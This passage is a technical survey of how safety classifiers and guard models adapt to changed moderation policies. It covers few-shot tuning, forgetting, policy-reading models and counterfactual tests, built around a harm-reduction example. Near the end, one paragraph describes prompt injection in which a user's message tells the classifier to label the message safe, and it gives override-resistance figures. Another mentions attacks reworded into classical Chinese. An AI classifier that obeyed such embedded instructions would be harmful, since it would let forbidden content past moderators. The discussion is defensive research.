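*Improving Few-shot Generalization of Safety Classifiers via Data Augmented Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Balashankar, Ma and colleagues, 2023) started with a classifier already trained on other rules. Its main data set was Social Chemistry 101, in which people judged everyday actions on a five-point scale from very bad to very good. The data set divides these judgements among five moral rules: harm, fairness, betrayal, authority and degradation. Balashankar and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 62B on 15,000 examples for each of four rules, then gave it five random examples of the fifth. They repeated this with each rule as the new one.

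Five new examples barely helped. The researchers then added the 100 examples from the old rules that shared the most words with those five. The table averages F1 over the five held-out rules.

| Training after the base classifier | Average F1 |
|---|---:|
| None | 22.9 |
| Prompt tuning on 5 new examples | 23.4 |
| LoRA on 5 new examples | 25.4 |
| Prompt tuning on 5 new and 100 random old examples | 24.2 |
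| Full fine-tuning on 5 new and 100 similar old examples | 31.5 |
| Prompt tuning on 5 new and 100 similar old examples | 37.4 |

Balashankar and colleagues report an improvement of 7 to 17 points from their method, but the gain over the base classifier ranged from 7 points for harm to 22 for degradation. The old examples had to be similar, since random ones added almost nothing. Tuning fewer parameters also helped. With the same 105 examples, tuning a prompt of about 50,000 numbers gave an F1 six points higher than tuning all 62 billion parameters. The best result was still well below the 53.2 of a classifier trained on thousands of examples of every rule.

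Adding similar examples also made the result less dependent on which five new examples the researchers had. For the harm rule, prompt tuning alone gave F1 scores from 9.0 to 31.6, depending on how the researchers chose the five. With 100 similar examples added, the range was 32.7 to 38.4.

On a second task, detecting toxic Wikipedia comments, five examples did help somewhat. Average AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.77 with prompt tuning and 0.79 with LoRA, and adding similar old examples raised it to 0.89. But the rules in that data set overlap heavily. Many obscene comments are also insults, so the base classifier had already learned part of what each "new" rule covered.

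### When an old example has the wrong label

The 100 old examples in this experiment could safely keep their old labels because each new rule covered additional situations without reversing earlier judgements. When a policy adds an exception, some old labels become wrong, and a search for similar examples finds exactly the ones with those labels.

Suppose the harm-reduction service takes five safer-use questions, labels them as allowed and searches the old training set for the 100 most similar messages. Many of the matches will be other safer-use questions, all of which annotators marked as harmful. If all 100 matches were safer-use questions, they would outnumber the five new labels by 20 to 1, and training would teach the old policy again. In this case, random old examples would do less damage than similar ones.

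Some of the neighbours would still be very useful. Requests for sellers mention the same drugs in the same slang but remain harmful under the new policy, so they show the model where the exception ends. The old examples closest to the false cures are messages about treatment and recovery. Most of these are harmless under both policies and are useful contrasts, but any false cures among them still carry the old label of "allowed".

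Old examples therefore help if the policy edit doesn't change their labels, and they are most informative if they also resemble the changed items. The service can read the 100 neighbours and relabel those the edit covers. This takes much less work than relabeling a whole training set, and it corrects the examples that would have done the most harm, so they serve as additional new labels.

### What Llama Guard's head start shows

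Inan and colleagues tested whether training a model on one policy helps it learn another faster. They fine-tuned Llama Guard and Llama 2, the general model it came from, on 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the roughly 5,000 training prompts in ToxicChat, which has its own definition of toxicity. Llama Guard did better than Llama 2 when both trained on the same amount of data. With 20% of the data, or about 1,000 prompts, Llama Guard performed about as well as Llama 2 did with all of it.

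Inan and colleagues measured performance by AUPRC, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold moves. A random ranking of ToxicChat would score about 0.07, the proportion of its examples that are toxic. Llama Guard scored 0.626 before any fine-tuning on ToxicChat, with the dataset's categories in its prompt. They recorded Llama 2's starting score as zero because it did not answer "safe" or "unsafe" at all. Part of Llama Guard's advantage was therefore that it had already learned the task and the answer format, which any classification training might have taught it.

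The researchers could have separated the two explanations by adding a third model, a copy of Llama 2 first trained to give one-word verdicts on something unrelated, such as spam. Any lead Llama Guard still had over that copy would have come from what it had learned about harm. Later evidence suggests that the form of the answer doesn't fully explain the lead. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller general model with LoRA to judge prompts in two ways, by generating a verdict or through a new head. After 4,000 examples, the generated verdicts had a balanced accuracy of 75.6%, against 73.0% for the head, so having to learn to write the verdict was not a disadvantage by then. If the same is true of Llama 2, Llama Guard's lead after some 5,000 examples must have come partly from something else, such as better features for harm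 or practice with prompts that people send to chatbots.

Even if the features explain the lead, they need not have come from Llama Guard's own labels. Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *GradSafe*, started from the chat version of Llama 2, which has had general safety training but no training as a guard model. Their method has four steps:

1. Pair a prompt with the reply "Sure" and compute the gradient, the list of changes to the model's weights that would make this reply more likely.
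2. Do the same for two known unsafe prompts and two safe ones, and find the parts of the model where the unsafe prompts give similar gradients and the safe ones do not.
3. Measure how closely a new prompt's gradient matches the unsafe pattern in each of these parts.
4. Fit a logistic regression on these similarities, using labels from the new data set.

With 20% of ToxicChat's training set, this classifier did about as well as Llama Guard fine-tuned on all of it. The chat model's safety training seems to be necessary. On XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that tests for excessive caution, a version without step 4 scored an AUPRC of 0.936 with the chat model and 0.574 with the pretrained model.

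This makes a recent general model with safety training a serious alternative starting point to the old guard model for deployers. But the ToxicChat experiments changed both the source of the prompts and the definition of harm, and neither experiment reports results for the prompts on which the old and new definitions disagree, so a model could learn faster on average and still get most of those prompts wrong.

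### Recent results

The most careful comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning for guard models is by Alderete and colleagues (October 2026). They trained two 400-million-parameter models on 29,095 labeled prompts from Aegis 2.0, repeating most runs with 15 random seeds. With the usual settings, full fine-tuning reached 84.6% balanced accuracy on the better model, an encoder, while LoRA reached 82.6%. The gap came from the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. After they tuned it for both methods, LoRA reached 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%, a difference well within the two-point margin they had set in advance.

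LoRA was much more sensitive to the learning rate than full fine-tuning was. At five times the usual rate, LoRA's balanced accuracy on the tuning data fell from 83.6% to 68.0%, while that of full fine-tuning fell from 86.6% to 83.2%. A deployer therefore needs some labels for choosing the learning rate as well as for training. Alderete and colleagues used 1,099 labels to choose it, which is more than many deployers would have in total.

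They also got more out of each label by training the other model, a decoder, to write a one-sentence reason after its verdict. This raised its balanced accuracy with LoRA from 78.7% to 82.7%. A fixed sentence of the same length gave no improvement, and reasons borrowed from other prompts with the same label gave 60% of the improvement, so the content of the reason mattered. Part of the gain may come from a poorly chosen learning rate, since halving the rate improved the verdict-only model by 1.7 points. An annotator who already has the new policy at hand could note which clause decided each case, although nobody has shown that this helps with only 100 labels. The smallest training set in the study had 4,000 prompts, and the policy never changed.

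On an unfamiliar set of harmless prompts that look harmful, the trained models flagged between 27% and 66%, while an 8-billion-parameter general model given only instructions flagged 2% to 3%. Fine-tuning is therefore unlikely to stop the harm-reduction service's classifier from flagging safer-use questions unless the new labels include plenty of them. Training on reasons again helped, reducing the share flagged by the LoRA decoder from 66% to 29%.

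In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied a shift closer to a change of policy. They trained a small classifier on Jigsaw, a collection of toxic comments, and used LoRA to adapt it to DynaHate, a set of hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers. The update used 800 examples, mainly the classifier's likely false positives and false negatives and examples it classified with low confidence.

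| Classifier on DynaHate | Recall | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the update | 71.1% | 55.7% | 53.3% |
| After 800 random examples, half of them toxic | 81.7% | 58.6% | 52.6% |
| After 800 selected examples | 85.2% | 60.1% | 53.4% |

Much of the rise in recall may come from a new threshold. Xin and colleagues set the original classifier's threshold on Jigsaw and the updated one's on DynaHate, aiming for 85% recall each time. The updated classifier reached 85.2%, but their figures imply that it also flagged about 71% of the harmless comments, up from 63%. Without a test of the original weights with a threshold set on DynaHate, it is hard to tell what the LoRA update itself contributed.

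The experiment also needed more than 800 labels. To find toxic comments that the classifier misses, the method needs labels for the whole pool it selects from. That pool had 1,500 comments, and setting the threshold took another 1,500 labeled comments.

Some companies generate the labeled examples instead. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guard model from the security company Sangfor. For each new type of attack, such as harmful requests rewritten in classical Chinese, one AI agent writes about 4,000 paired examples and another checks them. Fine-tuning then takes about six hours, and the whole round takes about 16, including two hours of staff work. The company's earlier routine of hand labeling and repeated training took 40 to 90 hours. But a new attack is a new form of something the policy already forbids. If the policy itself changed, the agents would also have to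 apply the new definition correctly, or the model would learn the same mistake from all 4,000 examples.

### Forgetting what the new policy leaves unchanged

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities during later training. When a policy changes, some forgetting is intended, because the model has to stop giving the old verdicts on items whose labels changed. But it may also get worse at everything else.

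Balashankar and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, and it is reassuring. The moral classifier had an F1 of 53.2 on its original rules before the update, and between 49.9 and 54.1 after prompt tuning on a new rule, depending on the rule. On toxic comments, AUROC went from 0.81 to between 0.78 and 0.82. The updates were small, and most of their training examples came from the old rules, which probably helped.

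Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) report far worse results in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*. They used LoRA at rank 8 to train three guard models on 2,000 harmless examples of general instructions and answers, all unrelated to classifying harm. The share of harmful prompts refused fell from 85% to zero for IBM's Granite Guardian and from 35% to 5% for WildGuard. The measured separation between harmful and harmless prompts disappeared in Granite Guardian's last layer, and Llama Guard 3 lost about a quarter of its separation. LoRA can therefore cause forgetting even though it trains few weights.

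This experiment is weaker evidence about policy changes than it appears from the numbers. The test had only 20 harmful prompts, and the researchers looked for refusal words, although a guard model is designed to output a verdict. After training on 2,000 examples of a different task, Granite Guardian neither refused nor complied but wrote off-topic text, as one might expect of a classifier. Fine-tuning on new-policy labels would at least still train it to classify.

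Hossain and colleagues reduced the damage by adding a penalty during training. They used 80 examples to find the directions in the features that best separate harmful from harmless prompts, then penalised any movement along them. This brought Granite Guardian's refusals back to 75%. A deployer with a new policy would have to compute the penalty only on items whose labels stay the same, because otherwise it would also keep the relabelled items in their old positions.

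For the harm-reduction service, even slight forgetting would sharply lower precision, because unchanged messages greatly outnumber changed ones. Suppose fine-tuning corrects all 70 changed items and the model still catches every request for a seller, but it flags 5% of the 900 benign messages. Those 45 false flags would reduce precision to 47%, only 14 points higher than before the update, and F1 to 64%.

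A simple precaution, called replay, is to include examples of the unchanged rules in the new training set. A deployer that bought its guard model may not have the original training data, but it can run the old model on its own traffic and use the verdicts as labels wherever the policy hasn't changed. The service could do this for messages that don't mention drugs, treatment or recovery. The fine-tuned model would then learn to repeat the old model's mistakes on those messages, but it would be less likely to make new ones.

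## Can a model read the new policy when it classifies?

Fine-tuning stores a policy in a model's weights, so each new policy needs more labels and another round of training. A policy-reading classifier takes the policy text as input with each message, so a deployer who edits the text can change the verdict immediately, without new labels.

Let $p$ be the text of a policy. An ordinary guard model estimates $P_{\text{old}}(y = 1 \mid x)$, which applies to one policy only. A policy-reading classifier estimates

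$$P(y = 1 \mid x, p),$$

the probability that message $x$ is harmful under policy $p$. To adopt a new policy, the deployer replaces $p_{\text{old}}$ with $p_{\text{new}}$ in the input. This turns concept shift into covariate shift, because the correct label for a given pair of message and policy never changes and only the mix of pairs does. The model can still make errors on the new pairs, since the new policy may be unlike any in its training data.

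A model can also learn to ignore the policy. This can happen if every training example carries the same policy text, or if all the policies in the data would give each message the same label. In both cases the message alone determines the label, so training does not penalise a model for ignoring the policy.

### Switching categories off

The first Llama Guard already had its policy in the prompt. Its input contains a numbered list of categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user or the AI system, the conversation, and the required output format. But all of its training labels followed one policy, so Inan and colleagues altered the examples. In some, they removed categories that the message did not violate and kept the label. In others, they removed every category that the message did violate and changed the label to "safe". A request for a drug dealer was therefore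 labelled unsafe when the prompt listed the drug category and safe when it did not. They also shuffled the category numbers to keep the model from memorising them.

These examples train the model to switch whole categories on and off. They don't show what should happen when a category's description gains an exception, because the descriptions never changed. If the harm-reduction service deleted the drug category, it would remove the rule for all 90 drug messages, including the 30 requests for sellers. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) similarly describes Llama Guard as allowing users to exempt a category but requiring retraining for structural changes. Inan and colleagues were more optimistic and reported success with new policies in the prompt.

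Their evidence was a test on OpenAI's moderation set, again measured by AUPRC.

| Classifier | AUPRC |
|---|---:|
| Llama Guard with its own policy | 0.837 |
| Llama Guard with OpenAI's categories in the prompt | 0.847 |
| Llama Guard with OpenAI's categories, descriptions and 2 to 4 examples of each | 0.872 |
| OpenAI's own moderation service | 0.856 |

Most of the improvement came with the examples, which are new labels, although a few dozen were enough. Llama Guard did nearly as well with the wrong policy as with the right one, so the two policies probably agree on most of these items. A small gain in the average score does not show how many verdicts changed on the items where the policies disagree. Scores for single categories were lower, partly because Llama Guard's policy does not distinguish between hate, hateful calls for violence, and violence.

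### Opposite labels for the same message

A more direct method is to train the model on the same message under policies that label it differently. For example, a developer could pair the message "I'm taking MDMA on Saturday. How much water should I drink?" with each of the harm-reduction service's two policies. The label would be "harmful" when the input contains the old policy and "allowed" when it contains the new one.

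A model that ignores the policy gives the message the same probability of harm, $q$, both times. Its average training loss on the pair is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ln q + \ln(1-q)\big] \ge \ln 2 \approx 0.69,$$

with the minimum at $q = \tfrac12$, which is no better than guessing. A model that uses the policy can bring the loss close to zero.

With only one pair, the model could still learn a shortcut, either that the new policy allows everything or that it is just more lenient than the old one. Two more messages rule out both shortcuts.

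| Message | Label with the old policy | Label with the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm taking MDMA on Saturday. How much water should I drink?" | harmful | allowed |
| "Who sells MDMA near the station?" | harmful | harmful |
| "This powder ends heroin addiction overnight. Order today." | allowed | harmful |

With more than two policies, suppose a message is harmful under a share $s$ of them. A model that ignores the policy must then have an error rate of at least the smaller of $s$ and $1-s$ on that message's examples. This minimum is 40% if two out of five policies forbid the message. It is zero if all five forbid it, so such messages don't train the model to read the policy.

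Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, built a whole training set on this principle, which they call contradictory example training. CoPE is a 9-billion-parameter model that they made by fine-tuning Google's Gemma 2 with LoRA. They constructed the data as follows:

1. Write a moderately strict policy for each of seven areas: hate speech, sexual content, violent threats, harassment, self-harm, drug sales and toxicity. Each policy has a definition, a list of what it forbids, a list of exceptions and some borderline examples.
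2. Write four variants of each, from very permissive to very strict, by adding or removing prohibitions and exceptions. Every variant also uses different wording.
3. For some areas, make three to five smaller variants of each of these five policies by deleting single definitions or subcategories, such as one protected group in a hate speech policy. The rest of the text stays the same.
4. Label the same content under every variant.

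In the areas with smaller variants, this produced about 15 to 25 policies for the same content. Chakrabarti and colleagues expect a model trained on both extremes to follow any policy between them.

The method requires unambiguous policies. A model can rely on a general sense of what is offensive if a policy only forbids "offensive content about protected groups", but it has to use the text if the policy lists unusual groups and defines violence in its own way. Chakrabarti and colleagues therefore required an F1 of at least 0.9 between independent readings of a policy. In practice, they measured this by comparing an AI tool's labels under two wordings of the policy. Meta's rule on ketamine might not have qualified, because Meta and the Oversight Board interpreted it differently.

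They also left out criteria that depend on an author's intentions or on whether a claim is true. This matters for the harm-reduction service, because identifying a false cure requires knowing whether it works. The service could instead forbid something visible in the text, such as any promise that a product ends an addiction within days. The model would then need no medical knowledge, but it would miss false cures with more modest claims.

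The table gives F1 scores for CoPE, GPT-4o (a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024), and two guard models with fixed policies, Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma.

| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hate speech | 91% | 87% | 74% | 80% |
| Hate speech (public Ethos set) | 84% | 84% | 83% | 82% |
| Toxic speech | 90% | 75% | – | – |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% | 60% | 85% |
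| Self-harm | 88% | 88% | 73% | 78% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% | – | 52% |

Harassment was CoPE's weakest area, with a precision of 69% and a recall of 78%. Chakrabarti and colleagues could not tell whether this was because the data were inconsistent or because the task was harder. They say they also tested drug sales and violent threats but report no scores for either, so they give no result for the area most relevant to the service.

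The test used content and policies held out of training, but the held-out policies were variants of the same seven starting policies. It therefore measures how well CoPE follows a new version of a familiar policy, not a policy for a new kind of harm. On Ethos, the only outside data set in the table, CoPE's lead over Llama Guard 3 shrank from 17 points to 1. One explanation is that Ethos uses a fairly ordinary definition of hate speech, which a fixed classifier can match without reading the policy. The scores also average over all items, so they don't measure how often CoPE correctly changed its verdict when only the policy changed.

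Newer work applies the same idea to AI agents and images. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) edit a permission, condition, threshold or exception in the policy while leaving the record of an agent's actions unchanged. They also keep the policy fixed and change a fact in the record, such as whether the user had authorised an action. An edited exception is the kind of change the service needs, but they report no experiment that isolates the effect of these examples. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) reports such an experiment for images. Its training pairs a policy that blocks an image with another that allows it, and adds a loss that pushes the two scores apart. Removing parts of the method in turn showed that these matched pairs were essential for stable adaptation.

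### Turning policies into questions

Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, reduce a policy to a yes/no question, such as "Does this content promote violence?" Their model has 3 billion parameters. It reads a general instruction, the question and the content, and computes raw scores $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$ for the two possible answers. The final score is

$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}},$$

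and the default threshold is 0.5.

This format lets researchers combine data sets with incompatible categories, because every label becomes the answer to a question. Calvi and colleagues collected about 54.1 million examples; 45.2 million came from public text data sets and 4.5 million involved images. They paired harmful content with questions about the harm it contains, where the correct answer is "yes", and with questions about other harms, where the correct answer is "no". A model that only detects harm in general would answer "yes" to both.

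The remaining 4.4 million examples train the model to make finer distinctions. For each, a language model rewrote a safe text so that it contained one kind of harm but not a closely related one, called its sibling, and wrote a question about each kind. For the service, the message "Who sells MDMA near the station?" could be paired with "Does this message ask where to buy illegal drugs?" (yes) and "Does this message explain how to make illegal drugs?" (no).

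Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) give another reason to ask several questions about the same content. In *SafeVision*, they argue that an image guard trained on only one question per image overfits and follows policies less well, so they wrote six questions for each image.

To test adaptability, Calvi and colleagues designed a second taxonomy with 52 narrow categories. The category names and boundaries differ from those in the training taxonomy, and different language models generated the examples. Shieldstral scored an F1 of 91.3%, compared with 94.1% for the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss-safeguard models, which has 20 billion parameters and reasons in writing before it answers.

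On a similar validation set, they measured what each stage of training contributed.

| Version of the model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before safety training | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on public data | 90.8% | 46.0% | 61.1% |
| Trained on public and generated data | 75.9% | 95.0% | 84.4% |
| Final model, merged from three versions | 92.0% | 85.7% | 88.7% |

The untrained model always answered "no" and was right 37.8% of the time, so the correct answer was "yes" for about 62% of the questions. Answering "yes" to everything would therefore give an F1 of about 77%. Training on the generated data raised F1 above that level, but judging from the figures, the model still answered "yes" to about half of the questions whose correct answer was "no". Merging, which combines the weights of several trained versions, cut this share to about one in eight. Adding contrastive examples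 alone did not make the model reject the wrong category reliably.

Although the second taxonomy was designed separately, ten of its twelve broad groups have counterparts in training. One language model wrote the test items and another discarded those whose labels it did not confirm, which probably removed many ambiguous cases. The "no" items contain a related harm, such as kidnapping when the question is about physical violence. They don't test exceptions, where the policy allows a message that resembles a forbidden one.

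The question format may still suit the service, which could ask the model whether a message seeks a place to buy drugs and whether it promotes a miracle cure, and flag the message if either answer is "yes". Neither question would need to mention safer use. The model would have to distinguish a question about taking MDMA from a request to buy it, which resembles the sibling distinctions in its training. But each question needs its own pass through the model, so a policy with 20 rules would take about 20 times as much computation to apply as a policy with one.

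### Training on thousands of unrelated rules

CoPE and Shieldstral learn from policies about familiar harms. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) trained on rules from many kinds of business, such as "Do not give discounts" or an instruction to accept returns only within 60 days. They wrote about 500 rules by hand, used language models to expand these to 5,000, and combined them into 40,000 different policies. For each policy, a language model wrote a conversation between a customer and an AI agent. GPT-4o then checked the conversation against one rule at a time, and the whole conversation failed if it broke any rule. On 743 of the harder examples, human annotators agreed with 92.6% of the labels.

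Training used 40,000 of these conversations and 40,000 examples from ordinary safety data sets. A third of the examples included written reasoning. A final stage of reinforcement learning rewarded correct outputs on 11,000 examples. Experiments on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model show what each kind of data contributed. DynaBench, by Hoover and colleagues, tests classifiers on unfamiliar rules, and WildGuard is an ordinary safety test.

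| Training data | F1 on DynaBench | F1 on WildGuard |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 26.7 | 41.0 |
| Safety data only | 33.3 | 79.6 |
| Policy conversations only | 75.4 | 68.0 |
| Both, with 80,000 examples in all | 71.8 | 74.5 |

Safety training alone taught the model little about following unfamiliar rules. Existing guard models had the same weakness. Llama Guard 3 scored 13.1 on DynaBench, even though the prompt presented the rules as an extra category of unsafe content. The 8-billion-parameter DynaGuard scored 73.1, compared with 70.1 for GPT-4o-mini.

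DynaBench is a stricter test of new policies than CoPE's because none of its rules appear in the training data. People wrote an outline for each of its 543 conversations and used language models to help with the dialogue. Hoover and colleagues also used instructions from a public instruction-following test, word for word, as policies for DynaGuard. It caught 68% of the violations and wrongly flagged 14% of the compliant responses.

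On DynaBench, DynaGuard was wrong on 73.4% of the examples that depend on factual knowledge, 60.7% of those with multi-clause rules and 53.4% of those that require counting. It was wrong on only 1.4% of the examples with industry-specific policies and made no errors on very long inputs. Both of the service's edits resemble the cases DynaGuard often got wrong, since a ban on false cures requires factual knowledge and a drug rule with an exception has more than one clause. The service could avoid the second problem by replacing the broad rule and its exception with a narrower ban on requests to buy or sell.

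DynaBench also includes policies that permit content other guard models may flag, such as anatomical terms in a medical setting. This category is closest to the service's exception, and it is not among the three that DynaGuard found hardest. However, DynaBench's policies mostly govern what an AI agent says to customers, while the service screens what users write. The conversations also differ from policy to policy, so the benchmark does not measure how often a verdict changes correctly when a deployer edits the policy.

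Results from two developers suggest that a model's skill at applying a new policy is partly specific to the style of policy it was trained on. DynaGuard's accuracy was 80.1% on DynaBench but 64.1% on the agent records of Feng and colleagues. Their own 8-billion-parameter model scored 89.5% on those records and 76.8% on DynaBench.

### Reasoning about the policy first

A model can also work through the policy in writing before it gives a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models that do this, with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. They are based on an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for matching the judgements of human experts. When the reward depends on the verdict under a given policy, the model can learn which reasoning leads to correct verdicts.

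OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an internal test in which the model receives several policies at once. An item counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every one. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, while the general models they came from scored 32.5% and 32.1%. Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%.

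These scores are not as bad as they look. If there were five policies and errors were independent, a model with about 86% accuracy on each would be right on all five 46% of the time. With ten policies, it would need about 93% accuracy on each to get the same score. OpenAI does not say how many policies the test used, so a deployer cannot work out from the result how often the model would be right about a single policy.

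On OpenAI's public moderation set, both models had an F1 of 82.9%. On ToxicChat, the larger scored 79.3% and the smaller 79.9%. These tests provide little evidence about adaptation, because the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, which follows a fixed policy, did about as well on both sets in its loose mode. OpenAI also used its own policies or adaptations of them, not an outside deployer's.

OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still perform better than gpt-oss-safeguard reasoning from the policy, so a dedicated classifier may be preferable for more complex risks, but OpenAI gives no figures for the difference. The models can also take too much time and computing power to check all of a platform's content, according to OpenAI. It recommends the models when a harm is new or changing, when the domain is too nuanced for small classifiers, when labels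 are scarce, or when the quality of the verdict matters more than speed. A deployer with a new policy and few labels fits this description well, unless it has to block messages before anyone reads them.

### The cost of reading and reasoning

A classifier that reads a policy has more text to process than a fixed one. Putting a 1,000-token policy in front of a 50-token message makes the input 21 times as long. If the policy comes first, as it does in Llama Guard and Shieldstral, a server can process it once, store the intermediate results and reuse them for every message. This avoids most of the extra computation, although the stored results take up memory.

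Written reasoning is harder to speed up because the model generates its tokens one after another. At 20 milliseconds per token, a one-token verdict would add 20 milliseconds, while 300 tokens of reasoning would add six seconds. CoPE outputs a single 0 or 1 in less than 200 milliseconds on one data-centre GPU. Shieldstral also needs only one token, and the deployer can adjust the threshold applied to the score behind it.

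The benefit of reasoning depends on the test. DynaGuard can classify with or without reasoning, and its F1 on DynaBench was 73.1 with it and 72.5 without. Hoover and colleagues also trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on policy conversations alone, and found a larger difference on WildGuard. With labels only, the model scored 75.9 on DynaBench and 53.2 on WildGuard. After training with reasoning and reinforcement learning, it scored 75.4 and 68.0. Reasoning may therefore help most with policies unlike those in training, which is what a deployer needs. But the second version also had 11,000 examples' worth of extra training, so reasoning may not explain the whole gain.

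A written explanation also lets moderators check which clause the model applied and helps the deployer find unclear wording in its policy. DynaGuard can write its explanation after the verdict, so a deployer can act on the verdict immediately and request explanations only for flagged messages. Xu and colleagues and *SingGuard* also offer a fast mode and a slower one. However, an explanation does not prove that the model read the policy correctly. OpenAI warns that its models' reasoning can contain invented content that does not reflect the policy they were given.

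Reading instructions also creates a security risk, because a user's message can contain instructions that the classifier might obey, such as a demand to label the message safe. In a chat test where user messages tried to override the system's instructions, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model resisted 51.2% of the time, compared with 63.9% for the general model it came from. OpenAI did not run this test on classification. Feng and colleagues try to reduce the risk by putting the policy in the system's instructions and marking the material under review as untrusted.

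To save computing power, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers with high recall and sends only the content they flag to Safety Reasoner. In some cases it lets the reasoning finish after the user has received an answer. Even so, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of all computing power in some of OpenAI's recent launches.

The harm-reduction service could use its old guard model as the fast classifier. Suppose a reasoning model costs 100 times as much per message. Checking 1,000 messages with it would cost as much as 100,000 checks by the old model. Running the old model on all 1,000 and the reasoning model on only the 90 it flags would cost as much as 10,000 old-model checks. If the reasoning model made no mistakes, it would clear all 60 safer-use questions and keep the 30 requests for sellers, raising F1 from 46% to 86%.

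But the ten false cures would never reach it, so the service would have to select those messages another way, such as by keyword search. If that search added 50 messages and found all ten, the total would rise to the equivalent of 15,000 checks, still less than a sixth of what reasoning about every message would require.

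## Do policy-reading models follow the new policy or their earlier idea of harm?

A policy-reading classifier has usually learned from thousands of examples what its developers consider harmful before a deployer gives it a new policy. It can then reach a correct verdict either by applying the policy text or by recognising familiar kinds of harm. The two methods give different verdicts only on items that the new policy labels differently, and these are rare in most test sets.

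### Testing one item under two policies

Suppose the harm-reduction service gives its new policy to two models. The first ignores it and applies the old policy perfectly, so it misclassifies only the 70 changed messages. The second applies the new policy but misclassifies 7% of every kind of message. Both are 93% accurate overall, but on the changed messages the first is 0% accurate and the second is 93% accurate.

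A counterfactual test measures this difference directly. It keeps the item fixed, edits a rule so that the correct label changes, and checks whether the verdict changes too. Let $f(x, p)$ be the model's verdict on item $x$ under policy $p$, and let the edited policy $p'$ change the correct label from $y$ to $y'$. The model passes only if

$$f(x, p) = y \quad\text{and}\quad f(x, p') = y'.$$

The service could test a model with the message "I'm taking MDMA on Saturday. How much water should I drink?" and a rule against asking for help with "buying or using" illegal drugs. The message breaks this rule, but it becomes acceptable if the service deletes "or using".

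| Verdict under "buying or using" | Verdict under "buying" | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| flag | pass | The model follows the edit |
| flag | flag | The model treats any drug question as harmful |
| pass | pass | The model does not see the message as harmful under either rule |
| pass | flag | The model reacts to the edit in the wrong direction |

A model that ignores the policy gets exactly one of the two verdicts right, so its accuracy on such pairs is 50%, but it passes none of them. Flipping a coin for each verdict also gives 50% accuracy, but passes a quarter of the pairs.

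The test also needs policy edits that should not change the verdict, such as replacing "buying or using" with "purchasing or taking". Similarly, the model should still flag a request for a seller after "or using" is deleted. Without these checks, a model could pass by becoming more lenient whenever a rule gets shorter.

### Deleting only the broken rule

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, ran a version of this test on DynaBench, Hoover and colleagues' benchmark of unfamiliar rules. Each conversation comes with an average of 13.8 rules. When a conversation broke any of them, Li and colleagues deleted only the broken rules, so the correct verdict became "safe".

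When a conversation no longer broke any rule on the list, Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% with written reasoning. DynaGuard-8B, which Hoover and colleagues trained to follow custom rules, did so in only 36%.

When Li and colleagues deleted the entire list of rules, all three DynaGuard models labeled almost everything safe, and their F1 fell below 6%. DynaGuard therefore seems to need some rules before it flags a conversation, but it often doesn't need the particular rule that the conversation breaks.

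The three rates are not strictly comparable. A verdict can change to "safe" only if the model first flagged the conversation, and Qwen3-4B's accuracy and F1 with the full policy imply that it flagged well under half of the violations. The test also compares an 8-billion-parameter DynaGuard with 4-billion-parameter general models. Li and colleagues conclude that training on policies eroded DynaGuard's ability to reason about them, but showing this would require running the same test on the general model from which DynaGuard was trained.

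They also reordered the rules, which should change nothing. This experiment used GuardSet-X, another set of policy-based examples, and included GuardReasoner-3B, a guard model that writes out its reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, changed order | Verdicts that stayed the same |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 72.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 77.3% | 77.7% | 89.1% |
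| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.7% | 67.1% | 65.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7% | 74.2% | 86.7% |

DynaGuard changed fewer verdicts than Qwen3-4B without reasoning but lost more accuracy, so most of its changes were from right to wrong. A deployer who adds a rule at the top of a list could therefore change verdicts unrelated to that rule.

### Training a model to name the broken rule

Li and colleagues propose a model called Latent Policy Guardrail, or LPG, which reasons before each verdict without writing the reasoning out. It works in three stages:

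1. Work out what the user really wants, including any request disguised as role-play or a hypothetical question.
2. Find the rules that might apply and judge whether the conversation breaks them.
3. Output "safe", or "unsafe" with the number of each broken rule.

A larger model, Qwen3-32B, was given the correct verdicts for about 40,000 training examples and wrote out the first two stages for each. LPG learned to replace this text with ten steps of internal computation. At each step, it feeds its own features back in as the next input instead of producing a word. Each training example had a newly drawn and shuffled list of rules, which always included the rules that the example broke, so LPG could not rely on a rule's position.

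An edited version of DynaBench tests whether models follow the new policy or their earlier idea of harm. It shuffles the rules for half of the examples and, for 30% of the violations, deletes the rules that were broken.

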